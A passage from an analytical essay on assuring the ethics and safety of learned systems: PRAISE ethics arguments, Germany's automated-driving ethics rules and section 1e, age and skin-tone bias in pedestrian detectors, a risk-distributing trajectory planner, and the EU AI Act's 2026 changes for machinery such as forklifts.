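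Reducing the gap could make the software less accurate overall. Suppose pilots with rarer accents make 10% of the calls, and the error rate is 6% for them and 2% for everyone else, which gives a total of 2.4%. If retraining changes those rates to 4% and 3%, the gap shrinks from four percentage points to one, but the total error rate rises to 3.1%. The new version would do better on the bias objective but worse in the safety assessment. More recordings of the rarer accents might avoid the conflict, but if they do not, somebody has to choose between the two versions.

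EASA has some data on social acceptability from a survey of 231 aviation professionals in 2024 and 2025. The survey covered eight situations, including software that monitors a pilot's body and software that assigns crews to flights. Participants rated how comfortable they felt with each, how much they trusted it and whether they would accept it. The overall average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. About 89% wanted regulation of de-skilling, and 93% wanted regulation of the monitoring of pilots' bodies.

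These figures are hard to turn into a requirement. An average of 4.4 is slightly above the middle of the scale, but no rule sets the score at which a system becomes unacceptable. The participants were also mostly men with more than ten years' experience, and the survey did not cover passengers. People who learned their trade before AI can describe the skills they fear losing, but younger colleagues may never acquire those skills.

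In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA described its ethics theme as fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence. The more practical subjects had largely moved elsewhere by then, so the questions that remain under ethics are the hardest to test.

### An ethics argument built like a safety case

Engineers already use safety cases to support claims that no single test can prove. In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) apply this format to ethics. They regard safety as part of ethics because avoiding harm is an ethical aim. Their method, PRAISE, uses a notation for safety arguments that the University of York developed in the 1990s.

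The top claim in PRAISE is that using a system for a stated purpose in a stated context is ethically acceptable. This means that no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Separate arguments cover the system's benefits, its risks and its effects on human autonomy, and each produces a table of who is affected and how. An argument about justice then combines the three tables and addresses whether these effects are distributed fairly. Transparency supports all the other arguments, because nobody can judge a claim without the relevant information.

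Porter and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary driverless taxi service between a city's main railway station and the surrounding area. A much shortened version of their analysis could look like this:

| Group | Benefits | Risks | Effects on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Convenient and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, loss of privacy | The car may pick up other passengers against their wishes |
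| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, filming by the car's cameras | They cannot easily opt out |
| Human taxi drivers | None at first | Loss of work | They share the road with the cars but may have no say in their use |
| Operator | Profit | Legal claims, damage to its reputation | None |

The justice argument first rules out certain combinations of benefits, risks and limits on autonomy. No group may bear only risks, so the taxi drivers must receive a benefit or compensation, such as retraining. A group with minimal benefits must receive something more, and nobody's autonomy may be unduly restricted. If the developer cannot remove such a combination by changing the system or its surroundings, the developer should not deploy the system.

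The next step is to check whether the service would deepen existing inequalities. Disabled passengers might be unable to use it, or poorer residents might have to travel further to find affordable transport. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups compare their intuitions with ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until everyone finds the compromises acceptable. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. The city might, for example, publish air quality measurements and reconsider the service if air quality falls below an agreed standard. An engineer could monitor that standard like any other requirement.

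PRAISE is partly a reply to critics such as Luke Munn, who called AI ethics principles meaningless, isolated from engineering practice, and toothless. Porter and colleagues answer the charge of meaninglessness by defining each principle and providing a place to argue about conflicts between them. They address the isolation by using a format engineers know. Their reply on enforcement is less convincing. They expect regulators to increasingly use ethical frameworks in approvals, but a developer that skips PRAISE loses nothing unless a regulator or customer requires it.

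### Whether benefits and burdens can be added up

Part of the ethics argument can rest directly on failure rates. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people a year in the taxi district, 5 of whom use wheelchairs. Driverless cars then replace these drivers and injure 20 people a year, 10 of whom use wheelchairs. Injuries have fallen by 80% overall but doubled for wheelchair users. A safety case with a single limit for all injuries would pass, but the justice argument would fail unless wheelchair users gained something else from the service. The developer could fix this by setting a separate limit for wheelchair users, which would require more data for each group but no new kind of measurement.

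The calculation doesn't work for quantities in different units. Engineers can multiply the failure rates of a camera and a backup scanner, if the two fail independently, because both rates contribute to the same probability of injury, but they cannot subtract a resident's cleaner air from a taxi driver's lost income. Economists could put a price on both, but the total would still not show who gains and who loses, which is what the justice argument is supposed to be about.

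Porter and colleagues acknowledge that methods for measuring non-financial benefits, non-physical harm and restrictions on autonomy are not yet clearly defined. They also leave open whether there are limits to tolerable psychological harm or loss of privacy, and what those would be. Developers can record this uncertainty in the tables so the people judging the case know which entries are guesses.

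Failure-rate limits involve value judgements too. No experiment shows that 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour is acceptable and 10⁻⁸ is not. But regulators set the limit before any applicant arrived, and every applicant has to meet it. In PRAISE, each group of participants negotiates limits for its own system, so two cities could reach opposite conclusions about the same taxi. This may be right if their residents have different needs, but it also gives the developer a chance to influence the result. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend strong representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion from serving the most powerful participants.

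The participants also have to decide whose burdens count. A safety case for the taxi covers the roads and weather in its operational design domain. An ethics case could also cover the people who label its training images, the miners who extract its metals, and future generations affected by its emissions. Porter and colleagues warn that a narrow scope could let a system pass despite serious harm elsewhere, but they do not specify how wide the scope should be.

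## Germany's ethics rules for automated driving and the law made from them

Germany answered some of these questions for automated cars before allowing them to drive without a driver. A government commission wrote twenty ethical rules in 2017, and parliament put part of one into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. That part forbids a car to choose between people by features such as age when an accident is unavoidable. It addresses how a car chooses whom to hit, but a learned detector may miss some people more often than others without any such choice.

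### Fourteen members, twenty rules

The Federal Minister of Transport appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which first met on September 30, 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other 13 members included law professors, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the presidents of Germany's largest motoring club and its consumer federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. None represented an association of pedestrians or cyclists. The ministry (BMVI) published the commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, in June 2017.

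| Rules | Subject | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, 6 | Permission to drive | Official licensing; less harm than human drivers cause; caution about making automation compulsory |
| 5, 7–9 | Accidents | Avoid dilemmas by design; put human life before animals and property; do not select victims by personal features |
| 10–12 | Responsibility | Manufacturers and operators take over responsibility from drivers and keep improving cars already sold |
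| 13–15 | Networks and data | No total surveillance; protection against attacks; users decide about their data |
| 16, 17, 19 | Handover | Always clear who is in control; almost no abrupt handovers; the car can reach a safe condition by itself |
| 18 | Learning | Self-learning only if it makes driving safer and meets the safety requirements |
| 20 | Education | Driving lessons cover automated systems |

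The commission distinguished systems trained during development from those that keep learning in use. It wanted to keep the second kind out of safety-critical functions for the time being, as EASA does in aviation. It also asked how much safer than a human driver a car must be and which methods could show this reliably, but it answered neither question.

### Why the commission banned choosing by personal features

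Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable accident. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." The commission needed a careful argument to reconcile these positions.

The reasoning behind Germany's rules began with a 2006 judgment. The Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere instruments. Shooting down an airliner differs from programming a car in that the state knows whom it is about to kill, while a programmer who writes a rule years before an accident does not know who will be involved.

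The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but it lowers everyone's risk, and nobody knows beforehand who will be harmed. A rule for cars could be justified in the same way if it reduced the risk to every road user equally.

That condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose a rule to steer towards the smaller group cuts the average pedestrian's yearly risk of death from 3 in a million to 2 in a million. People who usually walk alone would more often be the smaller group, so their risk might rise to 4 in a million. They would have good reason to reject the rule, even though it saves lives overall.

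The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It could not agree on cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many can be saved. It held that passengers have no duty to sacrifice themselves, but that people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't. This is hard to apply to the commission's own example, in which a car on a hillside road can either drive over the cliff, killing its driver, or drive towards children playing in the road. The commission objected to letting a programmer make that decision for the driver, but a driverless car needs some instruction for such a case.

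Even the rule of putting people before property has exceptions, since damage to a road tanker or a city's power supply may injure people later. The commission adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would help in most cases.

### From rule 9 to section 1e

The federal government adopted an action plan to implement the rules on August 23, 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The 2021 law added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act for Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves under set conditions without needing a person to take over.

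Section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one protected interest or another, the system must consider the importance of each and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weight the lives further on the basis of personal characteristics ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale").

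Parliament left out the rest of rule 9, so section 1e does not explicitly ban offsetting victims against one another or give special protection to people who did not create the risk. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic, so a program that steers towards one person instead of five does not obviously violate the section. It might still conflict with the constitutional principle behind the 2006 judgment.

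### Four approvals and many test permits

A commercial driverless taxi service needs four things, as Kizilirmak (2026), in *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, explains:

| Approval | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Operating permit for the vehicle | The technical abilities in section 1e, including the rule on unavoidable accidents |
| Approved operating area | Whether particular public roads are suitable |
| Registration | Permission to use the vehicle on the road |
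| Passenger transport permit | Carrying passengers for payment |

The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) issues the first. The manufacturer must declare to the KBA that the vehicle has the required abilities. A state authority approves the operating area. The details are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a regulation that parliament amended in May 2026.

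Once the car is in service, a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person, can switch off the driving system or approve a manoeuvre from outside. The car must check manoeuvres the supervisor orders and refuse any that would endanger people. The vehicle's keeper must inspect it daily and have it maintained, and is liable for injuries even without being at fault. For accidents caused by automated driving, the law doubles the maximum liability for injuries to €10 million.

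No vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit on April 27, 2026, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The KBA had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or 4 functions, but nearly five years after the law passed, it had not cleared any vehicle for regular operation under the rule on unavoidable accidents. The studies and companies cited in the paper attribute this mainly to the lack of internationally harmonised rules.

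In July, the Chinese company Momenta also received a permit to test city driving throughout Germany (*Momenta erhält deutschlandweite Zulassung für Testfahrten der Stufe 4*, 2026), and an automated shuttle received a test permit in November (idw, *Erprobungsgenehmigung für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße*, 2026). Waymo plans to start test drives in Munich and to offer rides to the public towards the end of 2027. Volkswagen wants to begin series production of its driverless van in 2027 (Walsroder Zeitung, *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen*, 2026). The KBA may therefore soon have to decide what it will accept as evidence that a car does not weigh people by personal characteristics.

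### Detectors that miss some people more often

An assessor could find an explicit ranking in hand-written software, such as a table that assigns a child more weight than an adult. A neural network that detects pedestrians can expose some groups to more danger even though it contains no such table and its developers may never have thought about age.

Martim Brandao tested this in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) by adding age and gender labels to a standard collection of photographs. All 24 leading detection methods he tested missed children more often than adults. Differences in miss rates between men and women were not statistically significant.

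In the same year, Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern compared how well detectors found lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians in a large set of American driving images in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. The detectors scored about five percentage points lower on average for the darker-skinned group. Neither the time of day nor whether pedestrians were partly hidden explained the gap. Giving some training examples more weight reduced it.

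A larger study by Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues, first released in 2023, tested eight detectors on 8,311 images with 20,115 age labels and 3,513 skin tone labels. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. The first version also reported a gap of 7.5 points between darker and lighter skin, but the revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, emphasises age. The evidence is therefore stronger for age than for skin tone. All three studies tested research models on single images. Many driverless cars also use radar and laser scanners, which are much less affected by skin colour.

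Part of the reason may be the training data. David Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2024) labelled more than 90,000 people in common driving data sets and found very few children or wheelchair users. But balanced data would not fully solve the problem, because children are smaller and take up fewer pixels in an image. Suppose a detector can only find people who appear at least 50 pixels tall, and a one-metre object appears 1,000 pixels tall from one metre away. The detector can find a 1.75-metre adult 35 metres away, but a 1.10-metre child only 22 metres away. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop. That leaves 14 metres to spare for the adult and one for the child. The network in this example treats every pixel alike, so a sharper camera would help more than additional photographs of children.

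### How an average hides the difference

Suppose a detector misses 1% of adults and 5% of children, and its requirement allows it to miss 1.5% of pedestrians:

| | Pedestrians | Miss rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| Children | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.4% | 140 |

The detector passes even though children are 10% of the pedestrians and 36% of those it misses. Whether it passes also depends on where the developer collected the images, because the same detector would fail if children made up more than 12.5% of the pedestrians. Outside a school where half the pedestrians are children, it would miss 3% of all pedestrians.

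Section 1e would probably not prevent this. The rule applies when the car must endanger one person or another, and a car that has not detected a child is not choosing between people. The general duty to prevent and reduce harm does apply, but it sets no limit on the harm to any one group. The commission's comparison with vaccination fails here too, because the car does not reduce everyone's risk equally.

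Engineers applying the safety standards for cars would find the gap only if they looked for it. ISO 26262 would be little help, because the detector has not malfunctioned. An engineer using ISO 21448 could list a child at the roadside as a known hazardous scenario and test it separately, but a single accident rate for all road users would hide the difference again. ISO/PAS 8800 offers the best chance of finding it, because the developer can include age groups in the data and performance requirements, but does not have to. The child mannequin in the American braking test would expose a car that never brakes for children, but it reveals little about the 5% of real children whom the detector misses.

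Showing that a detector meets a separate limit for children would take far more data. If its true miss rate for children were 1%, a developer would need to test it on about 3,200 children to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1.5%. A sample that did not specifically seek out children would need about 32,000 pedestrians to include that many.

For a network that steers directly from camera images, an assessor could compare pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in whether the person is a child or an adult. Suppose the car brakes later for the child in 40 of 1,000 pairs, later for the adult in 10, and at the same moment in the rest. If age made no difference, a split this uneven would be extremely unlikely. Such a test could reveal both failures to detect children and a hidden preference based on age, without anyone interpreting the network's weights,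 but only if the simulated children look enough like real ones.

### A planner that distributes risk

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich have tried to program ethical principles directly, as they describe in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023). They drew on 20 recommendations by an EU expert group, published as the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020).

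The software generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each path, it estimates every road user's risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. It then compares the paths using five principles: low total risk, priority for whoever is worst off, equal treatment, responsibility for creating the danger, and a maximum acceptable risk.

Suppose the car wants to overtake a cyclist while a truck approaches in the opposite lane. With invented risk scores, and leaving out the truck driver, the choice could look like this:

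| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Leave more room, closer to the truck | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Stay behind | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The first way to overtake has the lower total risk, while the second spreads the risk more equally and is better for the person at greatest risk. The software's choice between them depends on the weights given to the principles. If the maximum acceptable risk is 5, the car may do neither and has to wait. Waiting is best by every measure in the table, so the software must also give some weight to making progress, or the car would hardly ever overtake.

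Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with a selfish version that considered only the risk to its own car. The ethical version exposed other road users to less risk but its own occupants to more. The comparison shows that engineers can turn such principles into working software and that the choice of principles changes who bears the risk, but it doesn't show which weights are right.

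The simulation also gave the planner the positions of other road users, so no one could go undetected. On a real road, a child the detector misses has zero risk in the planner's calculation, however much weight the planner gives to the worst off.

### Everyday risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that crash dilemmas get too much attention. They require a car with enough control to choose its victim but not enough to avoid the crash, which is unusual. Cars constantly have to trade safety against mobility in ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view. The German commission took a partly similar view. It acknowledged that cars did not yet have the information to predict the consequences of an accident reliably, and in its fifth rule it asked for defensive driving that prevents dilemmas.

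Passing a row of parked cars is one such situation. Suppose a child runs into the road 12 metres ahead. With the same reaction time and brakes as before, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops after about 9 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h is still moving at about 40 km/h when it hits the child. In both cases, the outcome depends on the car's speed when the child appears, not on a choice between victims.

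The objection applies more to the rule in section 1e, which matters only when somebody's life is already in danger, than to the Munich planner, which weighs risks throughout the drive. In the case of the parked cars, section 1e provides only the general duties to obey traffic rules and prevent harm, so the manufacturer has to decide how far below a 50 km/h speed limit the car should drive.

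## The EU AI Act and the 2026 change for machinery

While Germany wrote part of one ethical rule into its traffic law, the EU's AI Act of 2024 turned most of the 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* into legal duties for many kinds of product. The duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties, until August 2028 for products. It also removed machinery, such as forklifts and industrial robots, from the products to which they apply directly. Parts of the machinery industry had asked for simpler rules, but trade unions object that the change leaves workers less protected.

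### From seven values to Articles 9 to 15

Some AI systems are high-risk because of uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as selecting job applicants. Learned components in products fall under Article 6(1), which sets two conditions for being high-risk. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product.

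Makers of high-risk systems have to meet Articles 9 to 15. The Act's preamble repeats the seven requirements of the ethics guidelines, and six of them have a counterpart in these articles:

| Requirement in the guidelines | Duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9); reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
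| Privacy and data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data (Article 10) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Look for biases in the data and act against them (Article 10) |
| Accountability | Keep technical documentation (Article 11) and automatic logs (Article 12) |
| Transparency | Tell users what the system can do and how accurate it is (Article 13) |
| Human agency and oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it in use (Article 14) |
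| Societal and environmental well-being | None; the Act leaves this to voluntary codes |

A developer can answer no to the question about unfair bias in ALTAI, the guidelines' checklist, without breaking any rule, but a maker without measures against such bias would violate Article 10 of the AI Act.

### What to measure on a forklift

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes a forklift that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and brake. The AI fails to detect a co-worker who walks into the forklift's path from behind some boxes, and the driver has to brake.

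The AI Act sets no numerical limit on how often such a detector may fail. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which the maker defines. Article 13 requires the maker to state the accuracy in the instructions.

The accuracy a maker declares depends on which detections it counts. Suppose the forklift travels at up to 15 km/h, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. It then needs about 4.7 metres to stop. In 10,000 test encounters, the detector finds 9,990 people, but 90 of them only when they are closer than that. The maker could declare an accuracy of 99.9%, counting every detection, or 99%, counting only those that came in time. The second figure falls if the forklift carries a heavy load and has to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared to keep it from sliding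 off, because the forklift then needs 7 metres to stop and more of the detections come too late.

The AI Act does not settle whether 99% is appropriate. It requires a risk assessment but, unlike IEC 61508, has no scale for turning the result into a limit on dangerous failures. The maker could adopt the limit from functional safety, but a detector that misses 1 person in 100 would fail it by a wide margin. The maker could also choose a threshold that its detector already meets. An assessor may find that threshold too lenient, but the Act contains no figure to support the objection.

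To test robustness, the maker would repeat the encounters in poor light, with unusual clothing and with a dirty lens. Suppose dust raises the share of late or missed detections from 1% to 4%. Article 15 permits backup and fail-safe plans, so the forklift could check its lens and slow to 5 km/h when it detects dust. At that speed it stops in about 0.8 metres. The maker would also have to measure how often the check misses a dirty lens.

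Human oversight is the hardest of these duties to measure. If someone steps out 5 metres ahead of a forklift travelling at 15 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react has less than a metre left to stop. The stop button mentioned in Article 14 does not help when the detector has failed to trigger braking, because it only switches the detector off.

Article 14 also covers over-reliance. A maker could measure this by comparing how fast drivers approach blind corners with and without the system. If they drive at 12 km/h with it and 9 km/h without it, a driver whose detector fails needs about 5.6 metres to stop instead of 3.8. But the article only requires that the people overseeing a system can remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, so a maker might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual.

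### How product safety law supplies the detail

EU product law has left technical detail to standards since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. A law sets essential requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to work out the detail, reviews the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A maker who follows the cited standard is then presumed to conform to the law.

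Where the AI Act applies directly to a product, the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of the procedure that the product's own law prescribes. Some product laws let makers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the maker can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or "common specifications" that cover all the AI requirements. The Commission can write common specifications when standards are missing or inadequate.

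For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act does not require a new assessment for a change that the maker described in advance and the first assessment covered. This rule is a counterpart to the American change control plan for medical devices.

National authorities can order a maker to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. They can also impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and Regulation 2026/1744 extended this to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine fell from €15 million to €3 million.

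### One finished standard

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations for general and electrotechnical subjects, for AI standards. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

The only finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to control its design work, testing and records. It came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert lists it as in force since October 14. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the risk management standard was still a draft open for comment in May. A forklift maker therefore has no harmonised AI standard for accuracy, robustness or training data. The technical report TR 5469 covers some of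 these topics, and so will its successor, TS 22440, but neither gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

The delay has several causes. When the European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. It also decided against relying on ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI in organisations, because it concluded that the standard's concept of risk was fundamentally different from the AI Act's. Management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm, much as functional safety standards do. A company using the management definition might rate a detector by what a recall would cost, but under the Act's definition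 it has to consider injury to workers.

European standards in general take an average of six years to write. In October 2026, the Commission proposed cutting this to four, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). At the six-year average, standards requested in May 2023 would be ready in May 2029, nine months after the duties for products begin. In February 2026, the Commission was not planning to write common specifications but was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

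### Private committees and questions of rights

The missing standards may have to address whether a detector is allowed to miss wheelchair users more often than other people. This is partly a question of rights, but a private committee, JTC 21, is writing the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that the process is closed and that large technology companies dominate it. The committee does not publish its minutes or its members' affiliations. On its internal platform, even Commission officials can see only which national standards body appointed an expert, not who employs that person.

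Court rulings support part of the complaint. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In 2024, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them and overturned the Commission's refusal to do so, as Euronews (2024) reported.

In its defence, the European Commission argues that a standard has legal effects only once the Official Journal cites it, so drafts and minutes are not law. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. The Commission reviews the final text, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it afterwards. The Commission also considers industry's central role reasonable, because the work is highly technical and companies will be the main users.

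A questionnaire launched in 2025 found that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's members. ETUC leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

This is a good answer about who makes the final decision, but a weaker one about who shapes the text before then. A count of members does not show how much influence each has, and an independent consultant may have industrial clients, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients. Engineers' technical expertise also qualifies them to measure a difference in miss rates, but not to decide how large a difference is fair. If the standard left out the limit, each manufacturer would set its own,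 so the decision would be no more public.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work. But her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, found that important transparency issues remained. On November 27, she asked the Commission to act on them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

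### Section A and Section B

Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two groups, which determine how the high-risk requirements reach a product:

| | Section A | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Medical devices, lifts, toys, pressure equipment | Cars, aircraft, trains and, since July 2026, machinery |
| Source of the AI requirements | Articles 9 to 15 directly | The sector's own rules, once they include such requirements |
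| Who checks | The maker or a notified body, under the product's own law | Whoever checks under the sector's rules |
| Fines | Up to the limits in the AI Act | Those in the sector's rules |

The software for finding misplaced feeding tubes, for example, is a medical device and belongs to Section A. An aircraft's runway finder belongs to Section B, so its maker will have to follow the rules that the aviation regulator, EASA, is preparing, rather than Article 15 itself.

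For most Section B sectors, the Commission must take the AI requirements "into account" when it writes new rules, which gives it considerable freedom. The wording for machinery is stricter. The Commission must ensure by a deadline that the relevant requirements are "reflected" in the machinery rules and that the level of protection is consistent with the AI Act.

### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed

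**The definition of a safety component.** The Act already covered components that fulfil a safety function and components whose failure endangers people or property. Regulation 2026/1744 specifies that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The maker determines that purpose. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. On a forklift, the definition could work like this:

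| Learned component | Safety component? |
|---|---|
| Detects people and brakes | Yes, because its purpose is to prevent injuries |
| Chooses the shortest route to a pallet | No, if a bad route endangers nobody |
| Controls how fast the forks come down | Yes, if a malfunction could crush somebody |
| Shows the driver people nearby, sold as a convenience | Open to dispute |

Ståhl and Romani warn that further narrowing could exclude AI-supported braking, which the present text clearly includes. The display in the last row of the table is more likely to cause trouble, because its maker could call it a convenience and argue that drivers must look around anyway. But if drivers come to depend on the display, its failure endangers people.

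The high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, a delay of 16 months, and on August 2, 2028 for products, a delay of a year. The regulation's preamble attributes the delays to missing standards and the late appointment of national authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes more cosmetic than real because they mainly buy time.

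A product in Section A can also remain exempt from the duties for longer. A maker that sells even one unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. The regulation does not specify whether retraining a network counts as such a change. If it does, makers have a reason not to retrain an ageing network, just as they already avoid changing some older medical devices.

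By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where a Section A product may skip an AI Act duty because the law covering that product already provides equal or better protection. Medical device law, for instance, already requires risk management, so the Commission might relax Article 9 for the feeding tube software. It would have less reason to relax Article 10's rules on training data. It must make these changes through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts itself but Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

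### Why the machinery industry wanted to move

Ståhl and Romani report that sections of the industry lobbied for simpler compliance, citing European competitiveness. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, describes the overlap behind this in its article *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). A camera system that detects people near a machine could fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. EUROGIP expects that, after the change, manufacturers will not need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and the whole machine under machinery law.

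The saving is probably smaller than that suggests. ETUC is right that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. For Section A products, it made its requirements part of the existing assessment and let makers combine the paperwork for risk and quality management. The industry's better argument is that engineers would still have had to work with two laws and two sets of standards for one brake. One set of requirements written for machines could also be more specific about things like stopping distance. But the Commission has not yet adopted those requirements, so manufacturers cannot prepare for them.

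### The forklift in 2026, 2027 and 2028

Suppose the forklift's maker trains the detector, freezes it and builds it into the vehicle. Its duties change twice:

| | December 2026 | From January 20, 2027 | From August 2, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Machinery Directive of 2006 | Machinery Regulation | Machinery Regulation with added AI requirements |
| Main duties for the brake | Faults and errors in the control system must not create hazards | Also protection against tampering and a five-year log of safety software versions | Also data quality, accuracy, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports, if the detector is high-risk |
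| Outside assessment | No | Only if the detector is "self-evolving" | Only if the detector is "self-evolving" |

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for such systems built into a machine. If the machine is also designed to operate with some autonomy, its control system must keep it within its defined task and space. The control system must also record data on its safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time.

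The regulation does not define "self-evolving". In ordinary language, the word describes a component that keeps changing after sale, which would exclude a frozen detector. But the preamble justifies outside assessment by citing features such as opacity and dependence on data, which a frozen network also has.

Whether "self-evolving" includes frozen networks matters more for the forklift than the move to Section B. Most makers are likely to freeze their detectors, because TR 5469 accepts learning in service only where the AI cannot affect the safety function. A component is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the law requires an outside assessment, and the forklift needs one only if its detector counts as self-evolving. If frozen networks are excluded, the detector is not high-risk. The AI Act's requirements would then not have applied to it even if machinery had stayed in Section A, and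 the requirements added in 2028 will not apply either. If frozen networks are included, an outside body will have to assess the detector from January 2027, a year and a half before the AI Act's duties for products begin.

### Whether there is a gap

Moving machinery does not itself remove any protection before August 2028. The AI Act's high-risk duties for products had not started when the EU made the change, and under the new dates they would not have applied to forklifts before then either. Ståhl and Romani argue that the change temporarily leaves AI in machinery without an equivalent legal regime, and that the safeguards cannot wait until August 2028. However, that wait comes from the postponement of the duties, which deprived workers of a year of protection but affects lifts and medical devices just as much.

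They also write that the Machinery Regulation "contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations". That is too strong, because the Regulation has provisions on self-evolving systems, but these cover much less than the AI Act and do not require representative training data or a declared level of accuracy. In ETUC's forklift example, there is no record from which the driver or a safety representative could find out why the brake failed. The Machinery Regulation may require such a record, but only so that the maker can demonstrate compliance to an authority that requests it, and the driver has no right to see it.

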